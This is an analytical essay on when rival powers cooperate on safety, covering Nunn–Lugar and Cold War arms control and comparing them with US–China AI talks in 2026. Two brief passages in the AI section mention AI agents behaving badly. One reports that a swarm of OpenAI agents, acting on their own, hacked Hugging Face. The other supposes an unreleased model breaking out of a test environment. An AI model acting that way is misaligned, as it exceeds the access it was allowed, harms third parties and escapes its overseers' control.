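Some American and Soviet weapons scientists had known each other's work for decades. Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii, of the laboratory that built the first Soviet atomic bomb, both used explosives to create extremely strong magnetic fields. Fowler first heard of Pavlovskii in 1965 and met him in 1982. In the early 1980s the US Air Force was so impressed by one of Pavlovskii's generators that it asked Los Alamos to copy it. Fowler admitted the Air Force's request to Pavlovskii at a conference in 1983, and years later, during visits between their laboratories, Pavlovskii asked why the Americans had not ordered a generator instead.

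In June 1989 Pavlovskii gave Fowler a written proposal for joint research. Fowler took it home to Los Alamos, which had no way to respond. In February 1992, less than two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the US and Russian governments let the directors of their weapons laboratories visit each other. In *Nuclear cooperation essential*, Hecker writes that Russian weapons scientists did the most to push the governments to allow these visits.

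The laboratories started with basic physics, including research that Pavlovskii and Fowler had both worked on. As the scientists came to trust each other, they moved on to protecting nuclear material across the Russian weapons complex. Hecker traces the partnership to the Joint Verification Experiment, where many of the scientists had first met. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, became Russia's minister of atomic energy and the partnership's main supporter in the Russian government. In this case, joint work during the rivalry clearly helped the cooperation that followed.

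### Nunn–Lugar

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American senators began to worry that the Soviet government might lose control of its nuclear weapons. In November Congress approved a proposal by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to spend up to $400 million of the defence budget to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which most people called Nunn–Lugar.

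The Soviet Union left more than 11,000 long-range nuclear warheads in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The last three agreed to give up all nuclear weapons on their territory, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) reports that promises of American help contributed to their decision. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the totals for all four countries shortly before most of the weapons work in Russia stopped.

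| Item | Number in about 1994 | Removed by 31 May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 13,300 | 7,616 (deactivated) |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 728 | 492 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |
| Nuclear missiles carried by aircraft | 906 | 906 |

Removing the missiles, launchers, submarines and bombers cost the United States about $2.4 billion, nearly three quarters of it in Russia. The Defense Department spent about $840 million more to secure Russian warhead stores, and the Energy Department spent about $1 billion on stores belonging to the navy and the missile forces.

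The US Energy Department improved security at 39 naval warhead stores, 11 naval fuel stores and 34 sites of Russia's missile forces and defence ministry. The work included fences, hardened doors, alarms and central monitoring. The naval sites alone held about 4,000 warheads. The United States also helped build a storage centre at Mayak, in the Urals, with room for the nuclear material from 25,000 warheads.

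The United States also paid to close the old Soviet test site where the Joint Verification Experiment had ended. In 1995 it agreed with newly independent Kazakhstan to seal the 186 test tunnels in a mountain there, at a cost of up to $171 million, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *U.S., Kazakhstan Agree to Seal Nuclear Test Site*.

For several years the Russian authorities would not tell the Americans exactly how many warhead storage sites needed better security or let them visit to plan the work. An agreement in February 2003 gave the Americans some access, and a meeting between Presidents Bush and Putin in 2005 sped up progress. Russia never opened many of its weapons plants or gave full access to its biological facilities.

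American money does not account for all of these results. Many of the missiles and launchers had to be eliminated anyway under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. The money helped Russia carry out the treaty on time.

In *Epilogue*, the last chapter of a joint history by American and Russian scientists, Hecker (2023) points out that none of the West's worst fears came true. Russia had no disaster in its nuclear complex and lost very little material, and nobody stole or sold a nuclear weapon. Nobody can know how much of this depended on American help, and Hecker gives much of the credit to the professionalism and patriotism of Russian nuclear workers.

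### How the work ended

In the autumn of 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement that allowed Nunn–Lugar projects on its territory. The agreement expired in June 2013, and a narrower one replaced it. The Russian defence ministry took no part in the new one, so American help with dismantling missiles and guarding warheads ended. Much of that work was nearly complete. The Energy Department expected to continue helping Russia protect its civilian and industrial nuclear material.

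After Russia annexed Crimea in early 2014, both governments stopped meetings between their weapons scientists. On 16 December, Russian officials told the Americans that they would accept no more help in protecting Russia's largest stocks of weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance* (2015), which drew on the *Boston Globe*. A few projects survived, mainly in other countries.

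Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, told PRI (2015) that the Russian government could no longer present the country as weak and in need of American help, for political reasons. But Russia's complaints about the terms of cooperation predated the Ukraine crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Cooperative Threat Reduction Beyond Nunn-Lugar and Ukraine* explains that Americans could inspect Russian sites while Russians had no similar access in the United States. Russia also had to accept responsibility for accidents that foreign contractors caused. Its leaders came to describe such terms as forced on them by the United States when they were weak.

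Washington also contributed to the break. According to Hecker, it was willing to continue the security work but withheld approval for the joint science and nuclear energy projects that Moscow wanted.

### Was a settled lead the reason?

These years provide the best evidence for the view that cooperation must wait for a settled lead. Los Alamos could not answer Pavlovskii's offer in 1989, but both governments approved such joint work within weeks of the Soviet collapse. During the Cold War, neither side would have let the other's engineers fit alarms at its warhead stores. The United States could be generous because it no longer expected Russia to overtake it, and the Russian government had good reason to accept because it had little money.

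But the work was urgent because of poverty and disorder in Russia, not because of the American lead. Hecker writes that the West, having once feared Soviet strength, now feared Russian weakness. Impoverished guards and scientists looked after tens of thousands of warheads and more than a million kilograms of nuclear material, some of which a terrorist or a hostile government might have bought. If the Soviet Union had lost the Cold War but stayed rich and orderly, the United States would have had the same lead but much less reason to spend the money.

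China is a rough comparison. Washington refused to help it with weapon locks in the 1990s, although the American nuclear lead over China was larger than the lead over Russia. Few Americans feared that Chinese weapons would end up on the black market. The two relationships differed in other ways, but this danger explains the American choices better than the size of the lead does.

Under Nunn–Lugar, the leader paid to remove its former rival's weapons. This did not require the self-restraint that, according to the lead-first argument, a secure lead makes possible. The treaty that made both sides cut their long-range forces was signed in the last months of the Soviet Union.

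The end of the work also suggests that a settled lead is not enough to sustain cooperation. At market exchange rates, the Russian economy grew from about 2 per cent of the size of the American one in 1999 to about 14 per cent in 2013. Russia had become stronger, but it was still far from overtaking the United States.

Power transition theory can explain the break in cooperation by Russia's growing dissatisfaction. Hecker lists Moscow's grievances, including NATO's expansion and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Those who think a settled lead must come first can reply that Russia's recovery reopened the contest, and the annexation of Crimea can fairly be read that way. But in that case, a lead that looked permanent in 1992 lasted about 20 years, and the United States may have helped to shorten it by its own behaviour.

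Cooperation on equal terms was more durable. The New START treaty of 2010 limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces and let each inspect the other's bases. The inspections continued after Russia turned down American aid and annexed Crimea, and stopped only when the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020.

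## The United States and China on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have no AI agreement that resembles New START. Since 2023 they have made one shared declaration about nuclear weapons, held a few rounds of talks, and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Throughout this period, their companies competed hard, and Washington kept tightening limits on China's access to advanced chips.

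### The gap in late 2026

The American lead in AI models is a matter of months. Using scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its maker's computers. The research group Epoch AI reported a larger gap in hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

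Both estimates compare types of model and only indirectly compare countries. They leave out the stronger models that American companies have built but not released, so the real American lead is probably larger. China leads in open-weight models. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the leading closed models.

A lag of a few months means a larger difference in ability when AI is improving faster. If the length of the tasks that the best models can finish doubles every four months, a model three months behind can handle tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leader's, and one six and a half months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

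The American lead in chips is larger. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy, with a licence, was the H200, which Nvidia had announced three years earlier. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that about 75 per cent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, although the survey covered only a minority of the world's total.

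Neither government treats the ranking as settled, even in chips. Bessent describes the lead as something American companies have to defend. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China has objected to measures that would restrict its ability to catch up. Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, which a country resigned to second place would have less reason to do.

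### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later President Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would talk about AI.

American and Chinese officials held one day of talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

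Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment in nearly the same words. The United States, Britain and France had already made it in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to follow.

The commitment covers only the final decision. A president might have a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and AI might have produced the warning, estimated its reliability and ranked the possible responses. The president would still be in control as the statement defines it, but would depend heavily on AI. The statement does not restrict AI in early-warning systems, perhaps because neither government wanted to discuss how its own works.

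### The Washington summit of September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). He and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formally set one up. Relations over AI were already bad. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to distil American models, which China called groundless.

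In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Lim and Kok write that such incidents made calls for safety evaluations and common standards more urgent. The two governments had already discussed a dialogue in May, but the hack may have influenced what they chose to talk about. The idea for the 1963 hotline likewise came before the crisis that led to it.

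On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue was now in place and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that might threaten national security. The AI talks were part of a round of trade negotiations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). This may have helped, because both governments wanted the trade talks to succeed, but it also means that a trade dispute could interrupt the work on AI.

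Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the White House he told Trump that the two countries were competitors in AI but had even more room to cooperate, and that each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking about it. Both remarks come from the official Chinese account by Li and Yan (2026), *Xi Jinping Holds Talks With US President Trump*.

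Each government published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council issued the Chinese list. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. The two lists have the same substance, a dialogue about risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but differ in three details.

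- The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. The State Council calls it AI.
- The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue. The State Council wrote that they had agreed on its establishment.
- The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

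The difference over the name matters because officials will need a shared definition to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term SI. But the full Chinese list, CCTV News' *China and the United States Reach Eight Points of Consensus* (2026), uses the ordinary Chinese word for AI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, and no such system was involved in the Hugging Face hack.

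The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) concludes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but quotes analysts who thought the small steps were worthwhile.

At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that China had come round to the American approach. The reporter said China had long favoured broad international rules on AI ethics and human control, while the United States preferred narrow arrangements for warnings between particular parties. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to Washington directly (Sputnik, *Chinese Foreign Ministry on the China–US AI Dialogue*, 2026).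 China had accepted the leading state's format easily, because it required so little and China did not have to give up its own position.

### The Shenzhen summit of November 2026

The incident channel was apparently still unfinished in November. About a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Bessent said at a dinner in New York that he hoped to build a risk-notification channel with China and exchange norms for testing large models, according to Phoenix TV's *Bessent: US to Focus on "Super Intelligence" in Talks With China During APEC* (2026).

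Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the Chinese account by Yang and Wang, *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan, but it covers the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

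The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he put it more narrowly, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first of these versions would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Yang and Wang do not mention military decisions. Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, but only the American side has reported a military commitment. The evidence for that commitment is therefore weaker than for the nuclear statement of 2024, which both governments published.

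The evidence for an agreement on "minimum guardrails" is weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase for what the leaders agreed on in Shenzhen, but neither Yang and Wang's account nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview contains it. The phrase may be a loose description of the understanding about military decisions. BigGo Finance also reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

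It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *The US–China AI Dialogue: What Should They Discuss Next?* (2026) still described the session only as scheduled for that month. The AI discussions in Shenzhen may have replaced it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies near Miami. Reuters expects them to address tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for them to sign.

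### Keeping the lead while talking

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents held hands and briefly hugged, while their dispute over chips remained unresolved.

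Washington had combined talks and controls before. It tightened chip rules in October 2023, four weeks before Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, and again in December 2024, 16 days after the nuclear statement. The day after the 2024 controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The leaders still reached small agreements, while Washington kept tightening its controls.

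Bessent has given the clearest official explanation of this policy. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. He also said that the understanding on military AI was separate from competition and would not be affected by it. The American position is therefore to talk now while staying ahead. This differs from Amodei's 2024 proposal to gain a clear advantage and then negotiate from it, because Bessent did not offer to trade any of the lead for a later agreement.

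Bessent is right that keeping a human involved in military decisions does not slow down any laboratory. It could still put an army at a disadvantage in battle if a fully automated weapon reacts faster than one that must wait for a person. Each side would then want to know whether the other was really waiting for human approval, which is hard to observe from outside. Safety and competition stay separate only as long as keeping the promise brings little disadvantage.

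ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters in September, when speaking about the AI race, "Whoever wins with AI wins." In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

China also has reasons besides safety to want rules, and each government prefers the kind of cooperation that requires it to give up the least. On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Global rules could restrain the leading country more than the one behind, and they would give China a say in how American companies work. In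 September China had rejected Amodei's slowdown plan, which came with export controls.

### How far the agreements go

| Date | What happened | Step on the scale | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | One day of talks in Geneva | None; an exchange of views | Both governments |
| November 2024 | Humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons | A declaration, near the bottom | Both governments |
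| September 2026 | An AI dialogue | None so far; an exchange of views | Both governments |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Crisis communication | Both governments, though details are missing |
| November 2026 | Humans to be involved in military decisions | A declaration, near the bottom | The United States only |

Even the incident channel is mostly a plan. Neither government has announced who will staff it, which incidents they will report, or how quickly. Berkowitz noted these gaps in September, and the Shenzhen announcements did not fill them. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that a working system would need named contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. He also said it would require only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

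Earlier telephone lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record, and such a line is of little use if one side uses silence to show anger. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US secretary of defense.

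An AI channel has two further problems that the nuclear hotline did not. The first is that companies run the AI systems, whereas governments controlled the missiles, so US officials cannot warn Beijing about an incident that a company has not reported to them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also considers the lack of private-sector involvement an important gap. The second is that a useful warning may reveal a secret. If the United States told China that an unreleased model had broken out of a test environment, China would also learn roughly what the model could do.

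The two governments have not agreed on standards for testing models, inspections of each other's laboratories, or limits on what either may train, build or release. Abiri points out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

The record so far is compatible with both views of when rivals cooperate. The mid-contest view predicts crisis communication after a scare, and two months after the Hugging Face hack the two governments agreed to set some up. Supporters of the lead-first view can accept this, because they expect rivals in an open race to make only agreements that require little sacrifice, as these do. The absence of anything more ambitious fits their view slightly better, but the dialogue was only ten weeks old in early December, and SALT I took two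 and a half years to negotiate.

Bessent's idea of exchanging norms for testing models would be a better test. Comparing only general procedures would amount to sharing a simple safeguard, but comparing the tests themselves could show each side what the other's models can do and where their defences are weak. If the two sides compared tests while Chinese models were only months behind, that would support the mid-contest view. If either refused because the other might learn more, that would be evidence against it.

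## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table classifies each attempt at cooperation by the balance in the technology at issue and by what the two governments expected at the time. For the later cases, it also accounts for the Soviet collapse. Warhead ratios up to 1963 compare whole stockpiles, while later ratios compare weapons that could reach the other superpower's homeland.

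| Case | State of the contest | Who was ahead | Type of cooperation | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Open | US, the only country with bombs | Limit | International ownership and inspectors | No agreement |
| Open Skies, 1955 | Open | US, by far in warheads | Joint verification | Aerial photography | Soviet refusal |
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Open | US, 8 to 1 in warheads | Joint research | None needed | Agreed network, soon disputed |
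| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Open | US, about 8 to 1 | Limit | Each side's own instruments | Lasted almost three years |
| Locks for the Soviet Union, 1962 | Open | US, 7 or 8 to 1 | Safeguard | None | US described the idea |
| Hotline, 1963 | Open | US, nearly 7 to 1 | Crisis communication | None needed | Opened in August |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Open | US, nearly 7 to 1 | Limit | Each side's own instruments | Signed; still in force |
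| Missile freeze, 1964 | Open | US, over 4 to 1 in launchers | Limit | Inspectors | Soviet refusal |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Open | US, 3 or 4 to 1 in warheads | Limit, mainly on other states | Inspectors in non-nuclear states | Signed; still in force |
| Ban on multiple warheads, 1969–72 | Open | US, which tested them first | Limit | Disputed | No agreement |
| Accident and naval agreements, 1971–72 | Parity, partly settled | Equal in launchers; US 3 to 1 in warheads | Crisis communication | None needed | Outlasted détente |
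| SALT I, 1972 | Parity, partly settled | As above | Limit | Satellites | Signed |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Open | Unclear | Limit | None | Soviet violation |
| Apollo–Soyuz, 1975 | Settled US lead | US, after the Moon landings | Joint research | None needed | Successful flight |
| Locks for China, 1982 and 1990s | Settled US lead | US, by thousands of warheads | Safeguard | None | US refusal |
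| Ban on ground-based missiles, 1987 | Parity, in doubt | USSR in warheads, US in technology | Limit | Inspectors | Missiles destroyed |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Parity, in doubt | As above | Verification trial | Instruments at both test sites | Completed |
| START I, 1991 | Parity, in doubt | About equal in long-range weapons | Limit | Satellites and inspectors | Carried out |
| Nunn–Lugar and laboratory work, 1992–2014 | Settled US lead | US, except in warheads | Safeguards and joint research | American visits to Russian sites | Extensive, until Russia ended it |
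| Germ-weapon inspections and ABM Treaty, 2001–02 | Settled US lead | US | Limits | Inspectors; satellites | US rejected the first and left the second |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Settled US lead | US, except in warheads | Limit | None of its own | Both sides complied |
| New START, 2010 | Settled US lead | US, except in warheads | Limit | Satellites and inspectors | Inspections until 2020 |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | Open | US, by months in AI models | Declaration | None | Both published it |
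| US–China AI incident channel, 2026 | Open | US, by months in AI models | Crisis communication | None | Agreed, still unfinished |

Open Skies was President Eisenhower's proposal that the superpowers exchange plans of their military bases and photograph each other's territory from the air. Khrushchev rejected it the same evening. McDonnell explains in *Working with the Adversary* (2023) that the Soviets already knew where American bases were, so they would have given up more than they gained. The Moscow Treaty capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 2,200.

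### The pattern at each step

Rivals set up crisis communication both during open contests and at parity. This supports the view that safety cooperation can begin mid-contest, but only weakly, because people who think a settled lead must come first can concede that crisis communication need not wait for one.

A settled lead was neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing safeguards, although the largest programme came under one. The United States described its nuclear weapon locks to the Soviet Union during the arms race. It refused to help China when it was overwhelmingly stronger, then helped Russia from a similar position.

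The strongest evidence for the lead-first view comes from joint research. American and Soviet experts worked together in 1958 and 1988, while their countries were still competing, but they cooperated much more after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The record of limits on capability contradicts the strict lead-first claim. The superpowers accepted four such limits in open contests and three near parity. Under its settled lead, the United States signed two more, but it also rejected one set of inspections and left a treaty it had already signed. CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how many American supporters of binding treaties came to prefer aid projects and voluntary measures in the 1990s because these were faster. The George W. Bush administration went further and considered formal arms control dangerous if it hindered weapons the country might need. This reluctance to accept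 binding limits is what the mid-contest view predicts for a state that no longer has to bargain.

But the limits that rivals accepted while the contest was still open mostly did not restrict the race itself. The partial test ban allowed underground tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly bound other countries, and the United States had already given up biological weapons when it agreed to ban them. Only the moratorium stopped something both sides wanted to do, and the Soviet Union broke it. When a limit threatened to lock in the ranking, as the 1964 freeze did, the side that expected to lose by it refused. The lead-first view is therefore too pessimistic about limits in general but mostly right about those that would decide the race.

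### Measuring by economic output

Using economic output, as power transition theory does, changes the coding of three important cases.

| Case | By nuclear forces | By economic output |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Open, since the Soviets were building a bomb | Settled US lead, with the Soviet economy about a quarter as large |
| SALT I | Parity, partly settled | Settled US lead, with the Soviet economy a little over 40 per cent as large |
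| Nunn–Lugar | Parity, since Russia had at least as many warheads | Overwhelming US lead |

If the lead is measured by economic output, SALT I supports the lead-first view because it becomes a limit signed under a settled lead, but the Baruch Plan counts against the view because it becomes a failure under one. Nunn–Lugar supports the view only on the economic measure, since by warheads alone the most extensive cooperation in the table took place at parity. A supporter who picks the measure case by case can make almost any result fit.

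Even the nuclear balance can be classified in more than one way. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) traces SALT to American fears that the Soviets "would soon outpace us", which implies that the contest was still open in 1972. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that START I, usually seen as a deal between equals, tipped the balance towards the United States. By American estimates, in 1980 the Soviets kept 75 per cent of their strategic warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in fixed silos, while the Americans kept half of theirs on submarines, which are much harder to find. The treaty cut the Soviet missiles that worried Washington most and left advanced American weapons relatively unrestricted. On this reading, START I supports the lead-first view, but the leader used the treaty to restrain its rival more than itself.

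### Crises, verification, politics and third states

Four of the agreements or disclosures followed a scare within a year: the locks, the hotline, the partial test ban and the AI incident channel. A crisis can evidently start talks, but it doesn't determine what they achieve. *Summit Meetings* (2021), which uses data on American summits with Soviet and Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014, found that conflicts prompted summits but the summits did not help manage the conflicts. A new round of nuclear tests followed the Berlin crisis of 1961.

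The need for verification fits the record of accepted and rejected limits better than the superpowers' capability ranking does. None of the limits in the table that they accepted before 1987 required inspectors on their own soil, and most of the limits they rejected would have. McDonnell recommends inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating but not so intrusive that they become spying, a trade-off that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled formally.

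But better instruments cannot explain why Gorbachev let inspectors in. Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), attributes the success of those years less to technology or shifts in the balance of power than to changes inside the Soviet Union. If he is right, both views give too much weight to how the rivals rank.

Leaders' domestic needs help explain the timing of agreements. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, finds that by late 1970 Nixon had little to show in Vietnam or with China and was struggling to fund new weapons. The White House sped up the missile talks because it needed a breakthrough somewhere. Nixon still did not give up multiple warheads, so domestic politics explains the date of SALT I better than its contents.

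Cameron's main argument is that the superpowers used arms control to protect their shared dominance, especially by keeping West Germany and other states from getting nuclear weapons. The best evidence is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's first nuclear test in 1964 alarmed both governments, and in 1966 they agreed on the treaty's central article, even though the Soviet Union was still racing to catch up and the United States was fighting in Vietnam. Moscow accepted NATO's existing arrangements for American nuclear weapons, and Washington quietly let plans for a NATO nuclear fleet lapse.

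Both superpowers could sign because the treaty did not affect which of them was ahead. Their joint lead over everyone else was much more secure than either one's lead over the other. Someone who thinks cooperation must wait for a settled lead could call that joint lead a kind of settled hierarchy, but the superpowers did not have to settle their own contest before signing.

### What systematic studies found

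*US–Soviet Security Cooperation* (1988), edited by Alexander George, Philip Farley and Alexander Dallin, is the largest comparison, with 21 case studies of successes and failures. It started from the hypothesis that both governments wanted to manage their rivalry to control its costs and risks. The contributors asked the same 11 questions about each case. In his conclusions, George stressed how central an issue was to each side's security and how much each side depended on the other to deal with it. Both the importance of an issue and this mutual dependence can be high regardless of which side leads in capability.

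McDonnell objects that few of the 11 questions had clear answers. He asked seven simpler ones about Open Skies, the test moratorium and the 1966 compromise on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He found that cooperation did best when neither side expected a relative gain, officials were thinking years ahead, and cheating was hard to hide. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of so many factors, but his finding about relative gains matches the record on limits. That finding concerns how an agreement would change the balance, not who is ahead when talks begin.

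Steve Weber compared missile defences, multiple warheads and anti-satellite weapons in *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.-Soviet Arms Control*, first published in 1991. He started from game theory's "tit for tat", in which a player cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. He concluded that only one version of it, "enhanced contingent restraint", promoted cooperation. Under this strategy, roughly, a state holds back from an advantage it could gain and makes clear that it will keep holding back only if its rival does the same.

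Weber's comparison is useful because the same governments, at the same talks, limited missile defences but not multiple warheads. Which power was ahead overall cannot explain that difference. In his account, the leading power can also help bring about cooperation, since it often has the most to hold back, but it has to show restraint before its advantage is secure.

Other researchers used *event data*, long lists of reported actions scored from hostile to friendly. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, in *Three-Way Street* (1990), studied four decades of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and defended a strategy of cooperative first moves followed by reciprocity. Their later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), found that all three countries' behaviour was a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. However, Patchen and Bogumil, in *Testing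 Alternative Models of Reciprocity Against Interaction During the Cold War* (1995), tested three models of reciprocity and found little agreement among the results. The best model, in which each side adjusts to the difference between its own past behaviour and its rival's, had only limited support.

These studies suggest that a friendly move can bring a friendly reply even when neither side has a settled lead. But event data are much better at measuring how states treat each other from week to week than what they give up under an agreement. In such data, the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a friendly act, although the Soviet Union was expanding its germ-weapons programme at the time.

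### Forgotten failures

Historians can study a treaty more easily than an informal offer that a government rejected. Governments also avoid making offers they expect a rival to refuse. Even careful comparisons of strategies may rely on a favourable sample. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, for example, compares unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and negotiation, but takes its examples from arms races that did not end in war.

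In the table, rivals in open contests accepted four of seven proposed limits, or 57 per cent. Nobody knows how many refusals have been forgotten, but adding ten would reduce the rate to 24 per cent. Cooperation in open contests would then look much less likely, though a single clear exception is still enough to refute the claim that limits come only under a settled lead. The rate under settled leads may also be too high, since a comfortable leader may never make an offer.

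The two dozen cases are also not independent, because most involve the same two governments and negotiators learned from earlier talks. They therefore provide much less evidence than two dozen separate rivalries would.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked because it cannot. The more two states want to fight, the less they will support limits on their weapons. States that don't want to fight will accept limits easily but don't need them.

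In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) applies the paradox to the present. He writes that the United States needs no arms treaty with Britain or France, while Russia and China want to overturn the order that Washington wants to stabilise. He accepts regular communication with them but not negotiation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where he is vice president, similarly argues that adversaries pursue weapons programmes because of their hostile political goals and use arms control to gain advantages over the United States.

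Gray's argument is about hostility, so it supports the lead-first view less than it seems to. The paradox would remain even if the United States had a large lead over a rival that still wanted to overturn the existing order.

The best reply comes from Jervis, who argues that enemies can share military interests because each may prefer peace to a war that both would lose. A state that fears a surprise attack may strike first, and its enemy knows this, so both gain from weapons that can survive an attack and need not be fired in a hurry. Hostility increases the need for such measures without removing the common interest. He notes that the enemies refrained from using poison gas even in the Second World War.

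Another reply draws on *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by the historian John Maurer, which argues that states often use talks to pursue an advantage. This explains why bitter rivals sign treaties, though a treaty signed for advantage may do little for safety. Trachtenberg complains that the largest Soviet buildup of weapons for attacking American forces came after the ABM Treaty. He is right that the treaty did not prevent the buildup, but the American lead in strategic warheads also grew in the three years after the treaty.

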